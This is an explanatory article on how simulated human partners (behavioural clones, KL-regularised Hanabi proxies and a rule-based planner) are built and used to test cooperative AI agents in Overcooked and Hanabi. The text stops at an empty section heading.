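# Held-out models of human partners in the evaluation of human-AI collaboration

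## Why collaborative agents are tested with simulated people

A held-out partner model is a program that plays the human's part in a collaborative task. Researchers use it to test AI agents meant to work with people, usually before any person takes part. "Held out" means that the agent's training did not use the program or the data or settings behind it. The research mostly uses small games in which all players share one score.

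Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked and paired several agents with people in it. One of the kitchens has two pots. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves used only the top pot, which worked very well when their partner was another copy. People used both pots, so an agent would stand idle, waiting for its human partner to deliver a soup from the top pot, while the human was busy filling the bottom one.

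### The shared-reward game

A two-player shared-reward game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward at every step that is the same for both players. A player's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. If the game hides part of the state from a player, the probabilities depend instead on everything that player has seen and done so far.

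Write A for the agent's policy and P for the partner's. The expected return of the pair is

J(A, P) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ],

where r₁ to rₙ are the shared rewards over a game of n steps and E is the average over all the chance involved, both in the game and in the players' choices. (Some authors also discount later rewards.) J always takes two policies, so an agent has no score of its own, only a score with a particular partner.

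The best response to a partner P is the policy A that maximizes J(A, P). Self-play, which means training an agent with copies of itself, has a different objective. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write it as a search for the pair of policies A₁ and A₂, one for each player, with the highest J(A₁, A₂). At that maximum, each policy is a best response to the other, because otherwise a better replacement would raise J(A₁, A₂). But the objective does not include J(A₁, P) for any other partner P, so training does not optimize it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, describe the result as overfitting to the training partner.

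Hu and colleagues also point out that if a designer could accurately predict how people act in every situation, cooperating with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. Nobody has a model that accurate for a game of any complexity, and much of the research on simulated partners is about how useful an imperfect one can be.

### When a partner's mistake costs the team

Self-play has produced agents that can compete with human experts at Go and StarCraft without having trained with a human. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this success need not carry over to collaboration. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

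In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, where a perfect opponent would limit it to 3. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. No mistake by the opponent can leave the agent with less than 3. In the shared-reward tree, both players want a high payoff. The agent goes left because a partner who plays well would then choose the outcome worth 8. The human makes a mistake, and both players get 1, the worst payoff available.

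How bad the agent's choice was depends on how often the human fails to find the 8. If the human finds it with probability p, going left earns 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average. Suppose that going right always earned 4 (an invented figure). Under the same rules, the best choice would then be left with any partner whose p is above 3/7 and right with anyone else. An agent that had only played with a copy of itself, for which p is 1, would go left every time.

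Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in a kitchen. The human stands near a stack of dishes and a finished soup, and the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The pair would do best if the human added the onion and the agent served the soup, but the human looks likely to reach for a dish. An agent that assumes its partner will act optimally goes to get a dish too, leaving the pot without its onion.

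### Overcooked and Hanabi

Overcooked-AI, the environment Carroll and colleagues built, places two cooks on a grid of tiles. At each timestep a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the player (taking an onion from a dispenser, for example, or putting one down on a counter). Players put three onions in a pot, and the onions cook for 20 timesteps. A player then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. The team tries to deliver as many soups as possible within a time limit, which was 400 timesteps in the 2019 experiments. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty in coordinating comes only from the partner's behaviour, as *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes in choosing the game as its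 testbed.

Each of the five original layouts poses a different difficulty.

| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and collide easily |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others, and the pair must choose strategies to match |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
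| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone, so the pair needs a joint plan; collisions are not a problem |
| Counter Circuit | The efficient method is not obvious: pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it |

The kitchen with the neglected pot is Asymmetric Advantages. Carroll and colleagues saw similar rigidity in Coordination Ring. For any given part of the job, self-play agents usually allowed for traffic in only one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as informal, separate from the measured scores. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) still report scores on the original five layouts in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, where they count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

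Hanabi, the other common test, is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited number of tokens on a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. Because hints are scarce, good players use conventions to give them extra meaning, and a partner who does not share those conventions will misread them. The third misplayed card ends the game. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) scores such a game as zero, whereas Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points, so averages from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

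### Testing agents with each other

The easiest way to see whether an agent depends on its own private conventions is cross-play, in which two agents are trained separately and then play together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Coordination fails more often when there are more options. In a game that Hu and colleagues describe, two players score a point if they pick the same one of ten identical levers. Agents from the same self-play run settle on one lever and always score together, but agents from different runs match only one time in ten.

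For a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two training runs A and B as

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where the subscripts again mark the seats, so that each run's policy gets a turn in both. The gap between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score measures how much the agents rely on conventions that only their training partner shares. It can be enormous. Hu and colleagues trained a dozen Hanabi agents with one strong self-play method, which averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent would name a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner would take this as an instruction to play the second.

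Agents from separate runs of the same code might be too alike to test each other fairly. Wolski and colleagues checked this by varying the implementation details of a training method designed for unfamiliar partners. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between runs of a single implementation and 4.85 between different implementations, so the usual practice of pairing agents from the same code seems sound, at least for the one game and one method they tried.

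Cross-play still pairs AI agents with AI agents. Hu and colleagues call it a "cheap proxy", because a method whose agents cannot cooperate even with each other is unlikely to produce agents that cooperate with people. Success in cross-play is much weaker evidence than failure, since agents from the same method can share habits that no human has.

### What a study with people costs

The direct way to test a collaborative agent is to recruit people to work with it. Zhang and colleagues had 73 participants play 200 timesteps with each of several agents, paid them $19.46 an hour on average, and needed approval from an ethics board. A laboratory can do this once, at the end of a project, but developers want to compare dozens of versions of an agent along the way. Training by self-play takes millions of games, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*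 (2021) observes that an AI rarely has that kind of access to human players.

Testing with simulated people can be much faster than testing with real ones. Carroll and colleagues averaged each simulated score over 100 games of 400 timesteps, or 40,000 timesteps. In the user study of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people played 2,400 timesteps in four minutes. At that pace, a person would need over an hour to play 40,000 timesteps with one agent in one kitchen. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, measured the original Overcooked-AI software at roughly 3,400 timesteps a second, so it can run 40,000 in about 12 seconds, not counting the time that the players' own programs need.

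Human scores are also noisy. People differ in skill, and Hanabi scores depend on the shuffle, since some deals are unwinnable. Hu and colleagues dealt each deck to two different people, one for each agent under comparison, and alternated which agent came first. With 20 participants, the average scores still had standard errors of about 1.2 points on a 25-point scale. The 2025 Overcooked study randomised the order of the agents and lengthened its games from the usual 400 or 600 timesteps to 2,400, partly to reduce randomness.

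Studies with human partners are also hard to repeat. McDonald and Gonzalez had pairs of people play 20 rounds of Overcooked together, and the pairs improved steadily, so a human score depends on when in the session the researcher measures it. A person cannot unlearn an agent's habits, and another laboratory will recruit different people. Some participants barely take part. After excluding those who were inactive or had left the page, McDonald and Gonzalez kept 23 of 29 people in one study and 36 of 40 in the other. Their software makes such experiments easier to run, with ready-made waiting rooms, matchmaking and corrections for slow connections. Cheaper studies would weaken the cost argument for simulated players, but they would do little about repeatability. Dizdarević and colleagues give both reasons for building simulated players for Hanabi. A simulated player can start afresh for every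 game, and every laboratory can test with the same one.

### Training partners, held-out partners and people

Carroll and colleagues used simulated people in both training and testing. They recorded people playing Overcooked together, divided the recordings in two, and trained an imitator on each part by behavioural cloning (supervised learning that predicts a person's next action). An agent practised with the first imitator, BC, and adapted its policy to it. The second, H_Proxy, was the held-out partner model and played with that agent only in the test. Finally, they recruited 60 people online to play with agents that had trained with BC, in self-play, or in a population of other agents.

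BC and H_Proxy are the same kind of program, and only their place in the experiment makes one a training partner and the other a test partner. A high score with BC shows that the agent learned to play well with BC. A high score with H_Proxy shows that the agent's way of playing also works with a partner built from other recordings. Only tests with people, who learn as they play and differ from one another, can show whether it works with them too. Zhang and colleagues still use a similar sequence in 2026, starting with cross-play, then a behaviour-cloned human proxy, then human participants.

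Researchers hold a partner out for the same reason that they keep a test set in ordinary machine learning. A program that classifies photographs can score perfectly on its training pictures by memorising them, so its developers grade it on pictures that were not in the training set. An agent can also memorise a partner's habits, including which pot it favours and which side it passes on.

The comparison is imperfect because a partner's next move depends on what the agent has just done, whereas a photograph stays the same whatever label the classifier gives it. Two agents tested with the same partner can therefore end up in quite different situations. Sample size also works differently, since a thousand games with one held-out partner give a precise value of J for that partner but count as only one example in the test set.

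Studies also differ in how much they hold out. In the 2026 skill-discovery study, the agent's unfamiliar AI partners came from a separate population trained by the same procedure as its training partners, so they were new individuals of a familiar kind. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed testing agents with teammates they had never encountered, but recommended first showing the agent ten games that those teammates had played among themselves. Most Overcooked studies train and test on the same kitchen layout, so only the partner is new. Zhang and colleagues also kept the five original layouts out of their own agent's training, so its score on them reflects both new partners and new layouts.

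Held-out partners, like test sets, also lose their value if developers keep tuning their systems until the score goes up. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep their simulated Hanabi players on a server instead of releasing them. A team registers its agent in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games.

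## Building partners by imitating recorded players

H_Proxy and the simulated Hanabi players both began as behavioural clones of recorded players. Cloning requires recordings and a way to encode each situation as numbers, but no theory of how people think. Researchers must also make many decisions about which games and which clones to keep, and these affect how the resulting partner plays.

### Preparing the recordings

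Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing Overcooked-AI in pairs through a web page. A full game lasted about 1,200 timesteps. They threw out games that stopped early and games with very low scores, putting the cut-off in each kitchen at roughly what one person could have earned alone. (The rule cannot apply literally in Forced Coordination, where nobody can serve a soup alone.)

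| Layout | Approximate cut-off (points) | Games left |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 |

The cut-off removed pairs who were idle for most of the game, so H_Proxy imitates people who were more or less doing the task.

Next, they divided the games at random between BC and H_Proxy and cut each game into two single-player records, one per cook. A record lists every state of the game and the action that this player took in it. Each kitchen's recordings contained about 36,000 of these state-action pairs. H_Proxy got about half of them and trained on 85% of its share, or roughly 15,000 pairs per kitchen. The rest of its share was kept back to check its predictions. The training pairs are less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only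 about six to nine games and a player crossing the room with an onion produces a run of almost identical ones.

To make the most of so little data, Carroll and colleagues described each state with 64 hand-picked numbers. Most give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the nearest dispensers and serving area, and the nearest pot in each of five conditions (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking and ready). The rest record which way the player is facing, whether there is an empty counter alongside, and where in the kitchen the player stands. Relative positions help because "the onions are two tiles to the left" describes many different places, so an example from one is useful in the others. Agents trained by reinforcement learning had plenty of simulated games to learn from and used a complete encoding of the grid instead.

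The network's input is 64 numbers, all describing the present moment. They pass through two layers of 64 units each, and the network outputs a probability for each of the six actions. The network is very small, with fewer than 9,000 adjustable weights.

### Learning from one state

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For N examples, each a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the person took, the cross-entropy loss is

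L(θ) = −(1/N) [ln π(a₁ | s₁) + ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln π(a_N | s_N)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to action a in state s.

Take a state in which the player holds an onion and faces a pot that needs one. Suppose that a half-trained clone gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Action | Probability | Loss if the person did this |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.05 | 3.00 |
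| Down | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Left | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Right | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Interact | 0.60 | 0.51 |

If the person put the onion in the pot, the example adds −ln 0.60, or 0.51, to the total before averaging. If the person waited, it adds 2.30. A clone that guessed at random, giving every action a probability of 1/6, would have a loss of 1.79 whatever the person did.

Suppose the recordings contain this state ten times, and the player interacted seven times and waited three times. The clone's average loss is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 2.30, or 1.05. The lowest average it could reach is 0.61, by giving interacting a probability of 0.7 and waiting 0.3. A loss above zero therefore does not show that a clone is bad, since even a perfect clone would have a loss of 0.61 here because people do different things in the same state.

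The trained clone can either draw each action at random from its probabilities, which preserves the seven-to-three split, or always take the most likely action, in which case it never waits in this state.

Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator against a second network that learns to distinguish its play from a human's. Cloning performed better in early trials, so they used it throughout. In each kitchen, they trained five candidates for BC and five for H_Proxy from different random starting points, then picked one of each by hand. They aimed for an H_Proxy that scored slightly higher than BC, because H_Proxy represented the person and a clone usually plays worse than the person it copies. The researchers therefore partly chose the difference in skill between the two models.

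### Why clones play worse than people

The recordings contain only states that people reached, but a clone has to act in whatever states its own play leads to. A small mistake can put it in a state unlike any in the data. Its predictions are less reliable there, so it makes another mistake and drifts further from the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that a clone has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each timestep of entering an unfamiliar state. If it always recovered at the next step, it would spend an average of less than half a timestep in unfamiliar states during a 400-timestep game. If it never recovered, the average would be about 70 timesteps, or about 250 in an 800-timestep game. The cross-entropy loss could be the same in both cases, because it measures predictions only in the states that people visited.

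An agent may also behave in ways that are missing from a clone's training data, which in H_Proxy's case came from people playing with people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that a clone's response to a convention it has never seen is not well defined, and that an agent training with the clone may learn to exploit whatever it happens to do. An agent that never trains with the clone can't learn to exploit it this way, but the clone's replies to unfamiliar play are still arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly recording people with the current version of the agent and retraining the clone on the new games. This would suit a training partner better than a held-out one, because if the new recordings all featured one agent, the test partner would be better prepared for that agent than for its rivals.

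Compounding errors may not be the whole explanation. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied cloning with simulated robot arms and scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. A clone that chose a new movement at every timestep failed almost completely, while one that committed to 25 movements at a time did well. Compounding errors could explain this difference, since choosing more often gives a clone more chances to go wrong. But another clone also chose at every timestep, using a view of the scene that was up to nine steps old. It had just as many chances to go wrong, yet it performed strongly, though not as well as the clone that committed to 25 movements.

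Park and Levine suspect that hidden plans are part of the problem. People settle on a way of doing something and stick to it, so their next movement depends on a decision that the current state may not reveal. When the scripted demonstrator made a new plan at every step, leaving no earlier decision to miss, the gap between the two kinds of clone shrank but did not close. Robot arms move continuously, while Overcooked-AI has only six actions, so how much each cause matters could be different there. But Overcooked-AI players certainly have hidden plans too. A player who has decided to fetch a dish may be standing on the same tile, facing the same way, as one who is on the way to the onions.

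### Clones that get stuck and clones that cannot learn

In Overcooked-AI, the most visible failure was that clones got stuck. Two clones would repeatedly walk into each other, and because the state did not change, their action probabilities did not change either. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action once it has been stuck in the same position for three timesteps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on behaviour. H_Proxy is therefore a clone with a small hand-written rule added. If the rule depends only on position, it would also make a clone act randomly when it was sensibly waiting for a soup to cook.

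The problem was worse when clones always took their most likely action. In one set of experiments, Carroll and colleagues used agents that planned by searching ahead through their partner's moves, and they removed all randomness from the clones to keep the search manageable. An agent that planned with BC as its model of the partner, and then played with H_Proxy, often fell into a loop that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. If neither player has any memory or randomness, once the kitchen returns to an earlier state, everything that followed that state happens again.

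Because H_Proxy has no memory, it also cannot learn about its partner. In Cramped Room, agents trained by self-play kept to one route to the serving area, even when a person was standing in the way. People noticed this during the game and learned to keep clear. H_Proxy has no record of earlier collisions, so in the same state it is as likely to stand in the way the twentieth time as the first. To model people who learn, Carroll and colleagues suggest recurrent networks, which carry information from one timestep to the next.

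Park and Levine found that letting their clones see recent history lowered the loss but could make performance worse, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. One possible reason is that the next action in a recording usually resembles the last one, so a clone that sees the past can predict well by continuing what it was doing.

The Overcooked clones varied in quality from kitchen to kitchen. When paired with themselves, most scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues call BC "a very poor human model". Forced Coordination had the fewest recordings, but Counter Circuit had only one game fewer than Cramped Room, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the low scores. Good play in both kitchens depends on passing things across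 a counter. When one clone stalls there, the other soon has nothing to work with, which may be why small faults lowered the scores so much.

### Cloning Hanabi players

Dizdarević and colleagues had far more data for their Hanabi players. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. The two-player games alone contain about 6.6 million moves. The people played well, averaging 23.09 points out of 25 in two-player games and 22.94 in three-player games.

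All the games follow the H-group conventions, a documented collection of techniques for giving and reading hints. The recordings contain a variety of styles because players combine these techniques differently depending on their ability. But the players all come from a community that shares these conventions, so a clone of them does not model someone who learned the game from its printed rules.

The clone is a long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network. At each turn, it predicts one player's next move from everything that player has seen and done so far. Its weights are fixed during a test, but its behaviour can still change after a partner makes an unexpected move, because that move becomes part of the history used for all later predictions. Dizdarević and colleagues stress this difference from a clone without memory. The network may still not respond to a partner who plays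 strangely as a person would, since everyone in the recordings was playing with someone who knew the conventions.

During training, they shuffled the five colours at random, because a technique that works for red cards works equally well for blue ones. After every pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with copies of itself, and they kept the version with the best average score. As with Carroll and colleagues' choice of H_Proxy, the selection depended on how well the clones played rather than how well they predicted people. Park and Levine's results give some support for this approach. Their clones kept getting better at their tasks after their loss on unseen demonstrations had begun to rise, so the version with the lowest loss was not the best performer.

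Even with all this data, the clones were brittle. The two-player clones averaged about 19 to 20 points with copies of themselves, three or four points below the people they imitated. The three-player clones averaged about 5 and 7, mostly because of games in which the team misplayed three cards and scored zero. This happened in 76% of games with one three-player clone and 66% with the other. The lowest score in the recordings is 1, so apparently no human game ended that way. The clones had learned from players who avoided such situations, so they had almost no examples of how to play in them.

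### Improving a clone without losing its style

Reinforcement learning can teach a clone to stop losing games, but a clone that practises with copies of itself may also develop private conventions, as other self-play agents do, and no longer be a model of any human player. To prevent this, Dizdarević and colleagues start from the clone's weights and train by self-play for five billion timesteps with a penalty for moving away from the clone.

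The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a given history of play, it is

D = Σₐ π_BC(a) ln [π_BC(a) / π_HP(a)],

where the sum runs over all the possible actions, π_BC is the original clone and π_HP is the human proxy in training. Suppose that the clone gives a hint a probability of 0.6, a discard 0.3 and a play 0.1 (invented figures again). If the proxy moves to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the penalty is 0.10. If it moves to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.96. The formula tolerates changes of emphasis, but it is hard on a proxy that gives up something the clone would often do.

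The full training loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λD,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the team towards higher scores, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the score matters. At λ = 1, only the resemblance to the clone does. In between, the proxy can depart from the clone where this earns enough points to outweigh the penalty, and has no reason to depart where it earns nothing. The hope is that the clone's blunders disappear and its conventions survive. The penalty measures distance from the clone, however, and not from people, so it also protects any of the clone's errors that cost few points.

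Dizdarević and colleagues made two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games, each with its own λ.

| Proxy | λ | Average score: clone | Average score: proxy | Lost games: clone | Lost games: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no. 1 | 0.30 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two players, no. 2 | 0.20 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
| Three players, no. 1 | 0.10 | 5.2 | 20.9 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
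| Three players, no. 2 | 0.15 | 7.3 | 21.2 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

The proxies average much higher scores than the clones, almost entirely because they lose fewer games. Without the games that scored zero, the clones' averages are about 22.1, 23.1, 21.4 and 21.5, all within about half a point of the proxies' averages. The comparison is rough, because the games that the clones survived may have been the easier ones, but it suggests that reinforcement learning mostly fixed the clones' failures and left their ordinary play about as good as before. None of the proxies is stronger than the average player in the recordings.

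### Earlier work with search

The idea of strengthening an imitator while keeping it close to human play came from research on search, in which a program looks ahead before it moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) penalised the search for departing from the play of an imitator trained on human games. In the board game Diplomacy, played without negotiation, the resulting program predicted human moves as accurately as an ordinary imitator and won more against other programs. In Hanabi, a program with the same kind of penalty predicted human moves about as well as an imitator or better, and scored much higher.

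The closest forerunner of the Hanabi proxies is the 2022 method of Hu and colleagues. Before each move, their program estimates Q(a), the number of points that the team can expect after action a. It then chooses among the actions with probabilities proportional to

π_BC(a) × exp[Q(a)/λ].

A large λ again keeps the program close to the clone, but here λ can exceed 1. Suppose the clone discards with probability 0.6 and plays a card with probability 0.4, and the search estimates that playing will earn one more point than discarding. The program then plays 42% of the time at λ = 10, barely more often than the clone, and 64% of the time at λ = 1.

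Hu and colleagues had the program play many games in this way, drawing λ at random for each player. They trained a new clone on those games and could then repeat the process, using the new clone for the look-ahead. They always kept the original clone of human players as π_BC in the formula, so that the program would not drift from human conventions over repeated rounds. The final network takes λ as an input that sets its skill level. It averaged 21.81 points in self-play at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1, compared with 19.72 for the plain clone.

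Hu and colleagues wanted a range of skill levels because most players in a large collection of games are of middling ability, and a single clone tends to play at that level or below. An agent that practises only with such a clone may never learn to play with someone better. Hu and colleagues used their network as a training partner. The proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues are test partners, and each was trained with a single λ, so a tester cannot adjust their skill.

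### Checking that the proxies still play like people

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies had kept their human style, first by pairing them with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. They also trained another policy from the same clone with λ = 0, so that nothing in training held it to the human conventions. This policy averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and only 6.93 with two proxies, so stronger partners alone do not explain the clone's improvement. With two clones and one proxy, the median score was at least 17 in every combination, but the averages were far lower because the teams still lost many games outright.

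These results show that the clones and the proxies coordinate well with each other. They are weaker evidence of human likeness than they might seem, because every proxy started as a clone and was penalized for departing from the clone's behavior.

The second check compared the proxies' choices with moves people made in games left out of the training data for both the clones and the proxies. The two-player proxies' most likely move matched the person's move 63% of the time, and the three-player proxies' did so 43% and 44% of the time. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, so Dizdarević and colleagues also counted how often the person's move was among the proxy's top few. With two players, it was in the top two 82% of the time and the top four 95% of the time. With three players, it was in the top three 71% to 73% of the time and the top six 87% to 88% of the time.

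The proxies' predictions were slightly worse than the clones' in every case, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Dizdarević and colleagues fairly describe the two as similar, but reinforcement learning did make the proxies a little less like people. This is still the best of the three checks because it compares the proxies with people directly. It doesn't show how closely they resemble people when a partner plays unlike anyone in the recordings.

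The third check measured two habits in 50,000 games between proxies and compared them with the same habits in the recordings. "Information per play" measures how much a player knows about a card before playing it, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (both colour and number). "Communicativeness" is the share of turns on which a player gives a hint when one is available.

| | Information per play | Communicativeness |
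|---|---|---|
| People, two-player games | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two-player proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| People, three-player games | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three-player proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The values are very close, but two averages can rule out only large differences. For example, a player could give hints as often as people do but give the wrong ones.

Dizdarević and colleagues also went through one complete game move by move. The proxies followed the H-group conventions on 58 of 66 turns. On three of the other eight, the same player failed to play a blue 3 that it should have. The authors consider most of the mistakes human-like because the proxy seemed to be confusing one convention with another, but this is their own judgement of a single game. They say the ultimate validation would be games between the proxies and people, which they leave to future work.

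### How much the penalty matters

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the effect of λ, the strength of the penalty, by training a new two-player clone and making eight proxies from it that differed only in λ. The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves in the test games, with a loss of 0.47, and averaged 19.53 points in self-play.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Loss on human moves | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Lost games out of 5,000 |
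|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 7.39 | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 1.37 | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0.73 | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0.63 | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0.55 | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 0.50 | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 0.48 | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.47 | 1,166 | 113 |

With no penalty, the proxy learned to play Hanabi well, but not the way people do. It never lost a game with a copy of itself, and its average score was well above the clone's. However, its loss of 7.39 means that it typically gave the move a person made a probability of less than one in a thousand, whereas a loss of 0.47 corresponds to a probability of about 0.63. When this proxy played with the clone, the score was well below what the clone achieved with a copy of itself, and the same happened at λ = 0.01. Judged by self-play scores alone, both proxies would have looked like improvements.

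Raising λ from 0.20 to 0.70 adds about three points of accuracy but brings back the clone's weaknesses, with 113 lost games. The people in the recordings do not seem to have lost any games in this way, so these losses should not be attributed to realistic human error. The average self-play score was highest at λ = 0.13, at 23.42 points, and the number of perfect games was highest at 0.20. No single value is right, but anything from about 0.1 to 0.3 gave a proxy that rarely or never lost and still predicted people nearly as well as the clone.

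The experiment covers only two-player games, because repeating it with three players would have taken too much computing time. It therefore doesn't test the three-player proxies, which are more doubtful. Reinforcement learning had more to correct in them because they started from clones that lost most of their games, and it had more freedom to change their behavior because their penalties are the weakest of the four.

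### Choosing what kind of player to imitate

A clone trained on many people's play blends their behaviour. If half the players in Coordination Ring always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise, a clone without memory gives each direction a probability of one half wherever both routes are open, so it may change direction from one lap to the next. A recurrent clone can be more consistent, because its own earlier moves show which way it has been going, but a tester still cannot select a clockwise player.

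Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, add an input z that represents a player's style. During training, an encoder compresses a whole recorded game into a value of z, and a decoder learns to predict each action from z and what the player has experienced so far. After training, each new value of z produces a different partner, which keeps that value for the whole game. Liang and colleagues argue that a single human proxy covers only part of the range of human play. They use their generated partners to train agents, but a researcher could also fit the same model to separate recordings and draw varied test partners from it.

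Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, propose a clone that a tester could steer with words, intended partly for safety testing before deployment. A vision-language model first processes clips of the recorded behaviour and writes short descriptions of what distinguishes them. A second network learns to produce a numerical version of such a description from the last few moments of play, and the clone chooses its actions based on the current state and that description. Updating the description at intervals gives the clone a limited memory of what it has been doing. A tester can also supply the first description to request a particular way of behaving.

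In Overcooked-AI, Trivedi and colleagues compared this clone with an otherwise similar one without descriptions, pairing each with a human proxy for 100 games. With descriptions, the average reward rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in Cramped Room and from 215.8 to 227.6 in Asymmetric Advantages. They did not use Forced Coordination or Counter Circuit, the layouts where the 2019 clones were weakest. A higher reward with a proxy shows that the clone cooperates better, but not that it imitates a person more accurately.

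Their experiments with robot arms bear more directly on accuracy, because there they measured how far the states a clone visited were from those in the human demonstrations. In a box-aligning task, the distance fell from 0.70 for the plain clone to 0.05 with descriptions. In a stacking task, the version tuned for success came much closer to the demonstrations than the plain clone (0.75 against 9.43), but the version tuned for variety was further away, at 13.69. In the steering experiment, which also used the box-aligning task, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated how well the robot's behaviour matched the requested description. The average ratings were around 4 out of 5.

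## Building partners from a model of human planning

A clone is a good guide to human play only in the kinds of situations its recordings contain. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, also built a partner by programming a planner with the steps of soup-making and giving it human weaknesses such as slowness and imperfect route-finding. They call it a theory-of-mind (ToM) partner. In psychology, a theory of mind is a set of assumptions about how someone else makes decisions, and the planner has a very simple one about its teammate.

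### From a task list to a move

At each timestep, the planner goes through the following steps:

1. List the open tasks in order of priority, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup.
2. Look at the other player. If they are carrying something useful, assume that they will use it. If not, check whether they could pick up a useful object somewhere in front of them (within a 180-degree field of view). In either case, cross the matching task off the list.
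3. Choose a task from those that remain, either alone or by planning for both players.
4. Choose a path to the task, with or without allowing for the other player's movements.
5. Take the next action along the path, pause, or make a mistake.

Suppose one pot holds a finished soup, another still needs an onion, and the soup is higher on the list. If the other player is carrying a dish, the planner assumes they will collect the soup, so it goes for an onion. Without step 2, it might also go for a dish.

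In step 3, a planner that chooses alone takes the task at the top of the list. A planner that chooses jointly looks for the way to divide the first few tasks between the two players that takes the fewest total moves. In an invented example, fetching a dish would take the planner 3 moves and the other player 4, while fetching an onion would take the planner 4 moves and the other player 9. If the dish is at the top of the list, a planner that chooses alone fetches it and leaves the onion to the other player, for a total of 12 moves. A planner that chooses jointly swaps the two tasks, which reduces the total to 8.

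The planner's theory of mind consists of the two checks in step 2. It keeps no record of what the other player usually does, so it cannot learn that a particular teammate always looks after the left-hand pot. The only information it uses from the past is its current goal and whether it has been stuck for some time. If it has been stuck, it moves at random, much as the clones of Carroll and colleagues did.

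### Ten adjustable settings

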